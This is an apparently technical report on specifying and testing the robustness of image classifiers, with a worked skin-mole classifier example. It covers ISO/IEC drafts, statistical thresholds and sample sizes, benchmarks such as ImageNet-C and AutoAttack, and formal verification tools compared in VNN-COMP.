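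Networks that continue to learn need two comparisons, one on new data and one on older data, because they can forget. After a month of learning from a new phone's pictures, the classifier might do well on that phone's pictures but worse than before on those from older phones. A single test on the latest photographs would show only the improvement. ISO/IEC leaves the frequency of checks to the risk assessment, both for these networks and in ordinary operation.

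### A requirement for the skin classifier

Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend combining performance and robustness in one requirement that states the performance needed and the conditions under which it must hold. In their example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing under all the conditions in a named row of the grid. The same form works for the skin classifier. The numbers below are invented, and a contract would also specify the number of photographs in each test and an allowance for sampling error.

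1. Domain: The classifier handles photographs of one mole on an adult's skin, of any tone, from a phone on the supported list. The mole is at least 200 pixels across, the light is at least 50 lux, and blur spreads a sharp edge over no more than six pixels.
2. Ordinary conditions: In light of at least 300 lux, with up to two pixels of blur and no hair across the mole, the classifier shall refer at least 95% of suspicious moles and clear at least 90% of harmless ones.
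3. Difficult conditions inside the domain: The classifier shall refer at least 92% of suspicious moles and clear at least 85% of harmless ones in each of four cases, namely light of 50 to 300 lux, blur of two to six pixels, both together, and hair across the mole.
4. Stability: For at least 95% of moles, the classifier shall give the same answer on two photographs that a patient takes within a minute.
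5. Conditions outside the domain: The classifier shall ask for a new photograph, and shall pass the case to a nurse if the second one is also unsuitable. It shall recognise at least 95% of the unsuitable photographs in an agreed test set. If it rejects a photograph inside the domain, this counts as a wrong answer under items 2 and 3.
6. Groups: Items 2 to 4 apply separately to light, medium and dark skin.
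7. Repeat tests: The supplier shall repeat all tests before releasing a new model, changing the number format or adding a phone to the list. Every quarter, the clinic shall test a random sample of patients' photographs, with diagnoses by a doctor, against the same minimums.
8. Exclusion: The requirement doesn't cover photographs that someone has altered to deceive the classifier, because patients send pictures of their own moles and gain nothing from a wrong answer. The clinic's safety officer has approved this exclusion.

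Most of the length comes from conditions that a shorter text would leave for the supplier to choose.

### Three versions that fail

The requirement "The classifier shall give correct results irrespective of lighting and focus" gives a buyer and a supplier no test to settle a disagreement about whether it has been met. Taken literally, it cannot be met, because the classifier makes mistakes even in daylight, and a looser reading would permit almost anything. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) contains a similar sample requirement, to identify a person "irrespective of their pose with respect to the camera". Its sample requirement for ordinary performance includes a number, 0.93, but the one for robustness has none.

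The requirement "The classifier shall be at least 85% accurate on blurred and poorly lit photographs" doesn't specify how strong the blur is or how poor the lighting is. The network that Petrie and colleagues tested cleared 83% of the other lesions at the mildest blur and 35% at the strongest, so the result could depend on which blur the supplier chooses for the test. The wording also leaves unclear whether the requirement covers photographs that are both blurred and poorly lit.

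The requirement "The classifier shall be at least 97% accurate on the photographs it answers, and shall pass the rest to a doctor" sets no limit on how many cases go to the doctor. Shakir and colleagues tested a system that could hold back uncertain cases. On images like those it was trained on, it answered only 32% of cases and was right on 97.9% of those. On smartphone photographs, it answered 11.5% and was right on 93.0% of those. A classifier that answered only one very easy photograph in a hundred would meet this requirement, yet leave the doctor with almost as much work as before. The full requirement avoids this by counting a needless rejection as an error.

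### Conditions that nobody listed

A list of conditions, however long, covers only those its writers thought of. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes robustness as covering both known and unknown perturbations, and adds that the current approach to certification works to the extent that people can define the perturbations. On this view, a finite list leaves out the unknown perturbations, which are the part of "any circumstances" that most needs attention.

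A requirement can specify what should happen in a condition without naming that condition. Item 5, for example, applies to every photograph outside the domain. A picture without a clearly visible mole is outside the domain whatever the reason, so nobody has to list scanned letters, dogs and pictures taken through frosted glass.

That reply works only for surprises that violate an attribute. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a rare disease can satisfy every attribute in item 1, and, as Young and colleagues found, the network's confidence may not reveal the problem. Developers need a process for finding such cases, like the one in ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles. It sorts driving situations by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the standard to an emergency brake, developers search for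 unknown hazardous situations during validation, reclassify those they find as known, and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. The standard allows some to remain, provided the chance of meeting one is small enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this remaining risk.

The quarterly check in item 7 can likewise reveal conditions missing from the skin classifier's list. If doctors find that the classifier misses melanomas under tattoos, the clinic can add tattoos to the list, either as a difficult condition with its own minimum or as a reason to reject the photograph. A supplier can then claim robustness to the conditions on a dated list. This claim is narrower than robustness as defined in 25059, but a tester can check it. The first patients with tattoos would still get wrong answers, and a quarterly check could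 take up to three months to reveal the problem, or longer if the sample contained no tattoos.

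## Testing robustness statistically and setting thresholds

The requirement for the skin classifier sets minimum scores, but a tester can only estimate the classifier's actual scores from a sample of photographs. Clause 7 of the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers the estimates, and clause 8 covers the data. ISO/IEC describes five ways to measure robustness. Three give a pass or fail against a threshold, and the other two only compare the robustness of several networks.

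| Method | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance in ordinary conditions minus performance in changed ones | Pass or fail |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases in which the system responds wrongly to a perturbation | Pass or fail |
| Violation probability | Estimated chance that a random perturbation breaks a required property | Pass or fail |
| Separability | Estimated smallest change that alters the answer | Comparison only |
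| Curvature | How sharply the network's outputs bend as its inputs vary | Comparison only |

### Drops and targeted tests

ISO/IEC considers the performance-drop method especially useful for conditions outside the intended domain. The perturbations should be realistic, such as power-line noise in a heart recording. For example, if a tester blurs 2,000 photographs of moles and a skin classifier's accuracy falls from 94.0% to 90.5%, the performance drop is 3.5 percentage points.

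Targeted tests suit perturbations that the tester understands well enough to imitate. ISO/IEC takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. A tester might swap two neighbouring letters in a sentence and check that the output stays the same. Another test might add a positive phrase to a review and check that the program's confidence in the label "positive" doesn't fall by more than a set amount. The result is the percentage of cases that fail.

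The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose blur turned 100 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy would drop by 3.5 points, a net loss of 70 right answers, but 130 answers would have changed, which is a failure rate of 6.5% in a targeted test of stability. The classifier would pass a 4-point limit on the accuracy drop but fail a 5% limit on changed answers.

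A stability test is often cheaper because it doesn't require correct answers. A clinic could run one on sharp and blurred versions of 10,000 mole photographs without any diagnoses, but it would need a diagnosis for every mole to measure the drop in accuracy.

### Estimating how often a property fails

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues estimate the probability that a network violates a given property. They argue that asking only whether a violation exists is too crude. If one does, a yes-or-no answer doesn't tell a manufacturer whether violations are common enough to matter.

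The method needs a distribution of perturbations and a number that measures how close the network is to a violation. For the skin classifier, this number could be the score for the wrong answer minus the score for the right one, so that zero or more means a violation. Counting violations among random perturbations would be simplest, but if one perturbation in a million causes a violation, a tester would need about 100 million tries to see 100 of them.

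Webb and colleagues therefore use multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. A tester could start with 1,000 random variations of one photograph, none of which changes the answer. The tester keeps the 100 that come closest to changing it, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and randomly alters each copy, rejecting any alteration that falls below the level already reached. Suppose that after three rounds of this selection, 400 of the 1,000 variations give a wrong answer. The estimated probability of a violation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or four in 10,000. Developers can also study the actual wrong answers found along the way.

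If the running estimate falls below a preset minimum, the method stops and reports a probability of zero. This zero is a statistical estimate and doesn't prove that no violation exists. The method also needs the classifier's scores, because you can't tell from the answers "refer" and "no referral" how close a photograph came to getting the other answer. A buyer who sees only the answers would have to ask the supplier to run the test.

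ISO/IEC also cites a 2021 method by Tit, Furon and Rousset, which uses a hypothesis test to assess robustness. The network counts as robust around a given input if its estimated probability of failure is below a critical level. For all methods in this group, the draft requires that level to be chosen before the test.

Webb and colleagues' method requires a known distribution of perturbations, although the draft contrasts these methods with targeted tests, "where the perturbation is known in advance". The result depends heavily on that distribution. Suppose the classifier gets one particular mole wrong whenever blur exceeds five pixels. If the tester draws the blur evenly from zero to six pixels, the probability of a violation is one in six, or 17%. If the tester uses the real distribution, and only 1% of patients' photographs have more than five pixels of blur, the probability is 1%. With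 a critical level of 5%, the classifier fails the first test and passes the second, so a requirement needs to specify the distribution as well as the level. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk when the distribution is unknown.

An average over many photographs can also hide repeated failures on a single one. If the violation probability averages 0.1% over 1,000 photographs, each might fail once in 1,000 variations, or one might fail every time while the others never do. In the second case, one patient would get a wrong answer however often they retook the picture. To account for differences between inputs, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, suggest calling a network probabilistically robust if it is robust with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from the expected distribution. A buyer could combine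 this definition with the violation probability and require that, for at least 99% of photographs, no more than 0.1% of blur variations change the answer.

### Confident mistakes

The ISO/IEC draft includes two measures of uncertainty alongside the violation probability. The first is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With two answers, entropy is 1 bit if the model gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.08 bits if it gives one 99%. According to the draft, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness.

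This is a weak inference, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. A classifier that is 99% sure a melanoma is harmless has an entropy of 0.08 bits, the same as one that is 99% sure the melanoma needs a doctor. The program that always answers "refer" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible value. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that diagnostic systems may keep making confident but incorrect predictions when inputs fall outside the training distribution. Young and colleagues observed much the same when they tested their network on skin conditions that were not in its training data. Low entropy is therefore least informative in unfamiliar conditions, which robustness tests are meant to cover.

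The other measure is Monte Carlo dropout, in which a tester runs the same photograph through the network many times, randomly switching off different parts each time, and measures how much the results vary. ISO/IEC treats low variance as a sign of robustness and notes that the repeated runs take a lot of computing. But the photograph stays the same, so the test measures how much the answer depends on individual parts of the network. A classifier could do well on it and still change its answer when the picture is blurred.

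The draft gives no separate threshold rule for entropy or variance. Its rule for the group compares a violation probability with a critical level, and neither measure is a violation probability. They could still help a clinic decide which photographs to pass to a nurse, provided that somebody has checked the model's confidence against actual results. If the classifier reports 99% confidence on each of 500 blurred photographs, about 495 of those answers should be right.

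### Measures that only compare models

The term "separability" comes from research that links robustness to how far apart the categories lie in the data, but the method in ISO/IEC's example examines the network. It uses the steepest rate at which the network's scores can change near an input (the local Lipschitz constant) to estimate the smallest perturbation that could change the answer. If the score for "refer" leads by 0.4 and each pixel of blur can shrink that lead by at most 0.1, it takes at least four pixels of blur to change the answer.

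The steepest rate is hard to find, so the method samples some points and estimates the highest rate among all the points nearby. It does this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates maximums from limited records. If the estimate is 0.1 but the true maximum is 0.2, two pixels of blur could be enough to change the answer, and the supposed lower bound of four is wrong. Webb and colleagues report that an earlier estimate of this kind often exceeded the size of a perturbation already known to change the answer. They also object that the size of the smallest harmful perturbation is a poor guide to how common harmful perturbations are.

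Curvature analysis assumes that real data occupies a thin, smooth region of all possible inputs. Photographs of moles, for example, are a tiny part of all the ways to fill a grid with coloured pixels. A network transforms this region into another one, and a flatter result is taken as a sign that small changes in the input have less effect. The program that always answers "refer" again gets a misleadingly good score, because an output that never changes is perfectly flat.

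ISO/IEC states that testers should use these methods to compare models, not "in isolation as an absolute assessment". If a supplier reports that version 5 of a classifier has lower curvature than version 4, that is some evidence of progress, but it would not help a clinic decide whether version 5 is good enough.

### Three kinds of dataset

For every method, testers have to choose data that represents the condition they want to test. ISO/IEC distinguishes three kinds of dataset:

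- A common dataset contains ordinary examples, to which software then applies perturbations. A tester could take 2,000 sharp photographs and blur them by computer.
- Instance-level contrastive data consists of minimal pairs, which differ only in the condition under test, such as a steady and a shaky photograph of the same mole.
- Set-level contrastive data consists of two separate collections, one ordinary and one not. A clinic could collect 2,000 sharp photographs from some patients and 2,000 blurred ones from others.

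Computer-made blur is easy to produce, and the tester can control its strength exactly, but real camera shake may affect the classifier differently. Pairs of real photographs avoid this problem but are harder to collect. Separate collections are often the easiest to assemble from existing records. As with subgroups, though, one collection may contain harder cases.

In all three cases, the ordinary examples should resemble those in the intended domain. Test data should also be independent in meaning from the training data, as far as is practical. For example, a second photograph of a mole already pictured in the training set adds little to the test.

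Clause 8 also covers methods that retrain the network. In k-fold cross-validation, a developer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. According to the draft, similar results across the parts suggest a robust model. The draft also gives an example of bootstrap resampling, which retrains the network on random selections from the original data.

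These methods assess a way of training more than the particular network a clinic will buy. They also reveal little about conditions missing from the data. If all the photographs show moles in daylight, the classifier could fail under a yellow lamp even if the five results agree to within a tenth of a point. ISO/IEC acknowledges that cross-validation gives only a rough estimate of how well a system will maintain its performance, and suggests using it to compare algorithms.

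### Where a threshold could come from

The ISO/IEC draft requires someone to set a threshold before a performance drop, targeted test or violation probability can be used to judge whether a system is robust. The threshold must take into account the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice. The draft gives no threshold values and no procedure for deriving them from these factors.

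A single threshold for every system would make little sense. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems that classify medical images. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, was trained on Chinese images and tested on American ones. A threshold that suited the first test would be meaningless in the second. Tamponi and colleagues argue for separate standards for particular fields. Before the December 2025 draft of 24029-3, they doubted that this standard alone could be specific enough, and the draft's treatment of thresholds has confirmed their doubt.

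A clinic can often set a threshold based on the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose it receives 500 blurred photographs a month, of which 150 show suspicious moles, and decides that blur may cause at most five additional missed moles a month. The share of suspicious moles that the classifier refers may then fall by no more than 5/150, or 3.3 percentage points. A 4-point limit on overall accuracy would give less protection, because it would allow a net 20 extra errors a month, all of which could be missed moles.

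Doctors, patients and whoever is legally responsible for the service have to decide how many missed moles are acceptable, because this calculation doesn't settle it. A standard can at most require them to write down their reasons.

### Whether 2,000 photographs are enough

Suppose the clinic nevertheless agrees on a 4-point limit for the drop in accuracy. The skin classifier's accuracy drops by 3.5 points, so it passes under ISO/IEC's rule, which uses only the "measured performance drop". But another 2,000 photographs would probably give a slightly different result, and the rule doesn't account for that.

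Because each photograph has a sharp and a blurred version, the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed between the two. The share that changed is 0.065 and the drop is 0.035, so the standard error is √((0.065 − 0.035²) / 2,000), or about 0.56 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.1 points and a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 4.6 points. The estimated drop of 3.5 points is within the 4-point limit, but the interval extends above 4, so the test hasn't shown that the true drop is within the limit.

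A contract should therefore specify how the parties will treat this uncertainty. At least three rules are possible:

- The classifier passes if the estimate is below 4 points. It passes, at 3.5.
- The classifier passes only if a one-sided 95% upper bound is below 4 points. It doesn't pass, because the bound is 3.5 + 1.645 × 0.56, or about 4.4.
- The classifier fails only if a one-sided 95% lower bound is above 4 points. It passes, because the bound is about 2.6.

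The first rule is roughly neutral between buyer and supplier, but a fair number of inadequate products would pass. A classifier with a true drop of 4.5 points would pass a test of this size nearly one time in five. If the supplier could run the test four times with fresh photographs and report only the best result, the classifier would pass more than half the time. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report every test.

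The third rule makes it easier to pass with a small test. If a supplier used only 200 photographs, and blur turned 17 correct answers wrong and four wrong answers right, the estimated drop would be 6.5 points. But the lower bound would be about 2.8 points, so the classifier would pass.

The second rule seems the most suitable for a medical product because it requires the supplier to provide the evidence, but it also calls for a large test sample. If the drop and the share of changed answers stayed the same, it would take about 6,900 photographs to bring the upper bound below 4 points. Even then, a classifier whose true drop is 3.5 points would have only a 50% chance of passing, because half of all tests would produce an estimate above 3.5. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 15,800 photographs.

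Improving the classifier can be cheaper than enlarging the test. With a true drop of 3.0 points and 6% of answers changed, about 3,700 photographs would give the same 80% chance. A supplier should therefore aim for a drop some way below the limit.

Pairing sharp and blurred photographs of the same mole also reduces the number needed, because it removes most of the uncertainty that differences between moles add. If the photographs came from two separate collections of 2,000, the same accuracy figures would give a wider interval, from 1.8 to 5.2 points. Getting the upper bound below 4 would then take about 15,400 photographs in each collection.

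These figures assume that each photograph provides independent evidence. If the 2,000 photographs came from 500 patients with four moles each, and the system tended to succeed or fail on all of a patient's photographs together, the test could provide little more information than one with 500 independent photographs. The interval would then be about twice as wide, from 1.3 to 5.7 points.

A separate limit for suspicious moles is harder to verify because it applies to fewer photographs. If 600 of the 2,000 photographs show suspicious moles, and blur changes 6.5% of the answers on them too, the margin of error for that group is about two points. To demonstrate a drop below the clinic's limit of 3.3 points, the supplier would need an estimated drop of about 1.6 points or less.

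The earlier requirement for difficult conditions has four cases, three skin-tone groups and two minimums, which makes 24 results. If the results were independent, a classifier with a 95% chance of meeting each minimum would have only a 29% chance of meeting all 24. The parties should plan larger tests for the rarer groups and agree in advance on what happens when a result is inconclusive, such as collecting a fixed number of more photographs. They should not relax the rule to "most of the minimums", because the missed minimums could all be for patients with dark skin.

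### Failure rates close to zero

Some requirements concern failures that should almost never happen. A clinic might allow the classifier to answer "no referral" to at most 0.1% of scanned letters. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.1%.

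A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,740. For a limit of 0.01%, the supplier would need about 30,000 trials without any failure. The trials also have to be different enough from one another. If the supplier scanned 30 letters 100 times each, it would learn much less about other letters than about those 30.

Multi-level splitting can estimate much smaller probabilities with fewer runs. It works only for perturbations that a computer can generate, such as variations of a photograph, and not for tests that need new patients.

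### ImageNet-C and fixed lists of corruptions

Researchers have often compared models on a shared test instead of setting thresholds. An influential early example was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, frost and heavy image compression, to the ImageNet test photographs. Each type comes in five strengths, making 75 conditions.

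Its main score, mean corruption error, compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The tester adds up the model's error rates at the five strengths of each corruption type, divides each sum by AlexNet's, and averages the 15 ratios. AlexNet therefore scores 100%. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7%, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet.

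Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each model's error rate on clean images before making the comparison. By this measure, ResNet-50 scored 105%, meaning corruption increased its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Most of its advantage came from better accuracy on clean images. A buyer who saw only the 76.7% score could easily have concluded that the newer network resisted corruption better.

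The benchmark gave researchers a common list of conditions at a time when they often tested on different ones. Wang and colleagues describe benchmark testing as the usual approach for natural corruptions, and call for effective and widely recognised benchmarks. But developers can train their networks for the conditions on a published list. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked them not to train on the test corruptions, because a network trained on computer-generated frost may have learned to handle only that kind of frost. Scores from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. Even a current score would only rate a network relative to another one, and would not set a level at which a skin classifier becomes acceptable.

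### How strong an attack to use

A tester can apply blur at a specified strength, but the result of an adversarial test also depends on how well the tester searches for harmful changes. In clause 8, ISO/IEC proposes measuring the misclassification rate when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount. It names several search techniques, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent. The Fast Gradient Sign Method calculates once how to alter each pixel and takes a single step in that direction. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps, recalculating after each one and staying within the limit.

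The draft lists these attacks side by side, although they can give very different results. Suppose the skin classifier gets 200 of 1,000 photographs wrong under a single-step attack, 380 under a many-step attack and 430 under a combination of attacks. Its accuracy under attack is then 80%, 62% or 57%, even though the network and the size limit are the same. A supplier who has to show at least 75% would pass by choosing the single-step attack.

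Adversarial testing can show that a classifier fails on some inputs, but it can't prove that the classifier is robust, because an unsuccessful attack may have been a poor one. Wang and colleagues therefore describe adversarial testing as a way to find upper bounds on robustness. Tamponi and colleagues count even Projected Gradient Descent among the weaker attacks, which can lead testers to overestimate robustness.

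In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a test called AutoAttack and applied it to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test so that developers can't choose a convenient attack.

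In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a model that correctly classified 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Tsipras and colleagues had reported 42% in 2018 under the same limit, with a weaker attack. The 2024 model's accuracy on unaltered images was about 94%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would level off at about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. A threshold of 95% for this test would therefore be higher than the estimated human level.

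Random perturbations are a less severe test than attacks, because a model can classify a photograph correctly under 99.9% of random noise and still fail on one alteration that an attacker would find. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on both kinds of test, using 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases, training against attacks also improved results under random perturbations, and it improved them more than methods designed for random perturbations did. Those methods preserved more accuracy on unaltered inputs but gave less protection against attacks.

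A clinic concerned only about blur from unsteady hands could reasonably choose such a method and test with random blur. If it also wants protection against attacks, its requirement should specify the attack method, the maximum perturbation size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. It should also let the tester add stronger attacks later, since today's strongest attack may look weak in a few years.

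### Measures for the quality model

None of these methods is part of SQuaRE, which includes robustness in its quality model but has no formula for it. The closest SQuaRE comes is the technical specification TS 25058 (ISO, 2024), which gives guidance on evaluating each sub-characteristic of an AI system. According to its introduction, it contains no exact measurements or thresholds because these vary from system to system.

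The ISO clause on robustness begins with "normal operational conditions". Evaluators should define a bounded domain, check that the training and test data cover it, and test a wide range of conditions within it. For rare and abnormal events, they should stress-test the system and find its breaking points. If the skin classifier's domain ends at six pixels of blur and its accuracy falls below the required minimum at seven, it has a margin of one pixel. A buyer could use that figure, although ISO doesn't suggest how large the margin should be.

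ISO also recommends calibrating confidence scores on test data and having a backup process for outputs that are too uncertain. Calibration is sounder than treating low entropy as robustness, because it compares the scores with correct answers. But a calibration that holds for sharp photographs may not hold for blurred ones, so an evaluator should check both.

Other parts of the clause are less helpful. ISO lists regularisation and data augmentation among the actions for measuring robustness, but these are ways to improve a network during training. For robustness metrics, it refers the reader to clause 5.2 of TR 24029-1, where ISO (2021) lists performance measures for classification and interpolation (estimating values between known ones). ISO covers comparisons between conditions in the next subclause, under "contrastive measures".

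A second edition of 25058 is in preparation. According to ISO, it will contain a set of quality measures as well as guidance, and its title now includes the word "measurement". A working group has prepared a draft, but the project is still at an early stage.

Ahead of that edition, *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposes measures for the sub-characteristics that lack them. For intervenability, it suggests the share of interventions that succeed and the average response time. For functional adaptability, it borrows measures from research on continual learning, including backward transfer, which measures how learning a new task affects performance on earlier ones. Backward transfer would be negative for a skin classifier that got worse at handling pictures from older phones after learning a new task.

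The paper proposes three measures of robustness, covering model errors, unpredictable phenomena and dataset shift. The measure for dataset shift is the easiest to apply, because a clinic can compare results on old and new phones. Model errors include problems such as badly chosen training settings, which a buyer can't vary and which fit poorly with a definition that concerns changed circumstances. Robustness to unpredictable phenomena is harder still to measure, because any test has to use events that somebody thought of.

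The paper also describes a method for functional correctness that counts a requirement as met only if the share of successful runs exceeds a threshold. The resulting count is easy to report but does not show how far a system fell short. A classifier that meets nine of ten requirements scores 0.9 whether it missed the tenth by half a percentage point or by 30. The paper presents its measures as a starting point and leaves testing them on real systems to future work, so a contract that adopts them now should set its own thresholds and require that the underlying results be kept.

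## Proving robustness with formal methods

A skin classifier can give the same answer on thousands of altered copies of a photograph and still change its answer on the next one. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, each from 0 to 255. If each value can move by up to two steps in either direction, the number of possible versions has more than 83,000 digits, which is too many to test one by one. Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software and hardware, can cover all of these versions at once.

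ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is the standard for applying formal methods to neural networks. According to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

### What the standard asks for

ISO/IEC describes three steps. The developer first writes the network as a mathematical function, then writes the requirement as a statement about that function which is either true or false. Finally, a tool checks the statement and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

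Most of these statements concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given input if its decision stays the same for every input that differs from that input by at most ε (epsilon) in each value. This set of inputs is called an ε-ball. Local robustness can also cover other kinds of change. In ISO/IEC's example, the statement to prove is that a network that recognises a car in a photograph still recognises it when the picture is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees.

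A local robustness proof applies only to the input it was made for, such as one photograph. Global robustness covers all possible inputs, but it is harder to specify. ISO/IEC considers global robustness feasible where each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because a developer can then state which values will occur in operation. Developers cannot do this for the brightness of a single pixel in an image.

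When the required behaviour is stability, the developer must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. Two networks are comparable only if they perform the same task and the proofs cover the same domain and objective, so a supplier who has proved stability for changes of one step can't claim an advantage over one who has proved it for two. The clause sets no minimum for ε, so a buyer has to specify one.

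### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and keeps its decision as long as this margin is positive:

max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.35

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks consist largely of such units. At the given inputs, the margin is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.35. With ε = 0.1, x1 can range from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.3 to 0.5.

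The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each part separately. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and x1 + x2 − 0.5 is at least 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3. The margin is therefore at least 0 + 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. Since this bound is negative, it does not prove that the margin stays positive.

But the decision is stable. Neither bracket can fall below zero in this range, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, and the margin equals (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.35 = 2·x1 − 0.85. Its minimum is 0.15, at x1 = 0.5.

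The slack of 0.2 arises because x2 appears in both brackets. The first bracket is lowest when x2 is 0.5, and the second when x2 is 0.3. Interval bounds combine the two worst cases, although x2 can't have both values at once. In a large network the same thing happens at every layer, and the slack can grow until the bounds are useless.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε:

| ε | Lowest margin by interval bounds | True lowest margin | Is the decision stable? |
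|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes, and interval bounds prove it |
| 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 | Yes, but interval bounds are inconclusive |
| 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.05 | Yes, but interval bounds are inconclusive |
| 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 | No, a counterexample is x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0.4 |

The decision is stable for any ε below 0.175, while interval bounds can prove it only below 0.0875, which is half as far.

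### How better methods remove the slack

A method is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but not complete.

One remedy is to split the problem. If x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.4, interval bounds give a lowest margin of 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.35 = 0.05. If x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the lowest margin is 0 + 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. Both are positive, which proves stability for ε = 0.1. This technique, called branch and bound, can make an incomplete method complete, but the number of pieces can double with each split.

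Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it. Intervals are the crudest shape. A zonotope also tracks which quantities share a source of uncertainty. It would record x1 as 0.6 + 0.1a and x2 as 0.4 + 0.1b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. When the tool adds up the margin, the two terms with b cancel, leaving 0.35 + 0.2a, whose lowest value is the correct 0.15.

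Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries these lines through the network. At ε = 0.15, the first bracket runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so its ReLU bends within that range. A tool can replace max(0, z) with any line that never rises above it, such as 0 or z. Using 0 gives a lowest margin of −0.15, and using z gives 0.05, which proves stability. Building these tools well depends largely on choosing good lines quickly for millions of units.

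Solvers split each ReLU into two cases: it either passes its input on or returns zero. The whole network is linear within any combination of cases, so the solver can find the exact minimum there. The small example has at most four combinations, and only one is possible at ε = 0.1. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most of these without examining them, but difficult problems can still take days.

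### What current tools can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared such tools every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets a year later. The smallest network had about 100 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and the largest had 138 million.

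The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. But 1,080 of the problems concern very small language classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Without these, the share falls to 91%. It also varies a lot between sets:

| Problem set | Parameters | Problems | Proved by the winner | Counterexamples |
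|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is, because some problems for the largest network let only a single pixel change. Transformers, by contrast, contain self-attention, which weighs each part of the input against the others. ISO/IEC describes it as the hardest part of a transformer to verify. The proposers removed the easiest problems from the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets, so the winner would probably do better on a random sample of images.

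Vibecheck, which placed second, solved 3,108 problems without a wrong answer. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which suggests that the need for expertise is becoming less of an obstacle to building a verifier.

### Wrong answers from tools that claim proof

A verifier is software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including cases where a counterexample was missing. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, which its developer attributes mainly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one. The published totals don't separate false proofs from badly recorded counterexamples, though a false proof would matter much more to a buyer.

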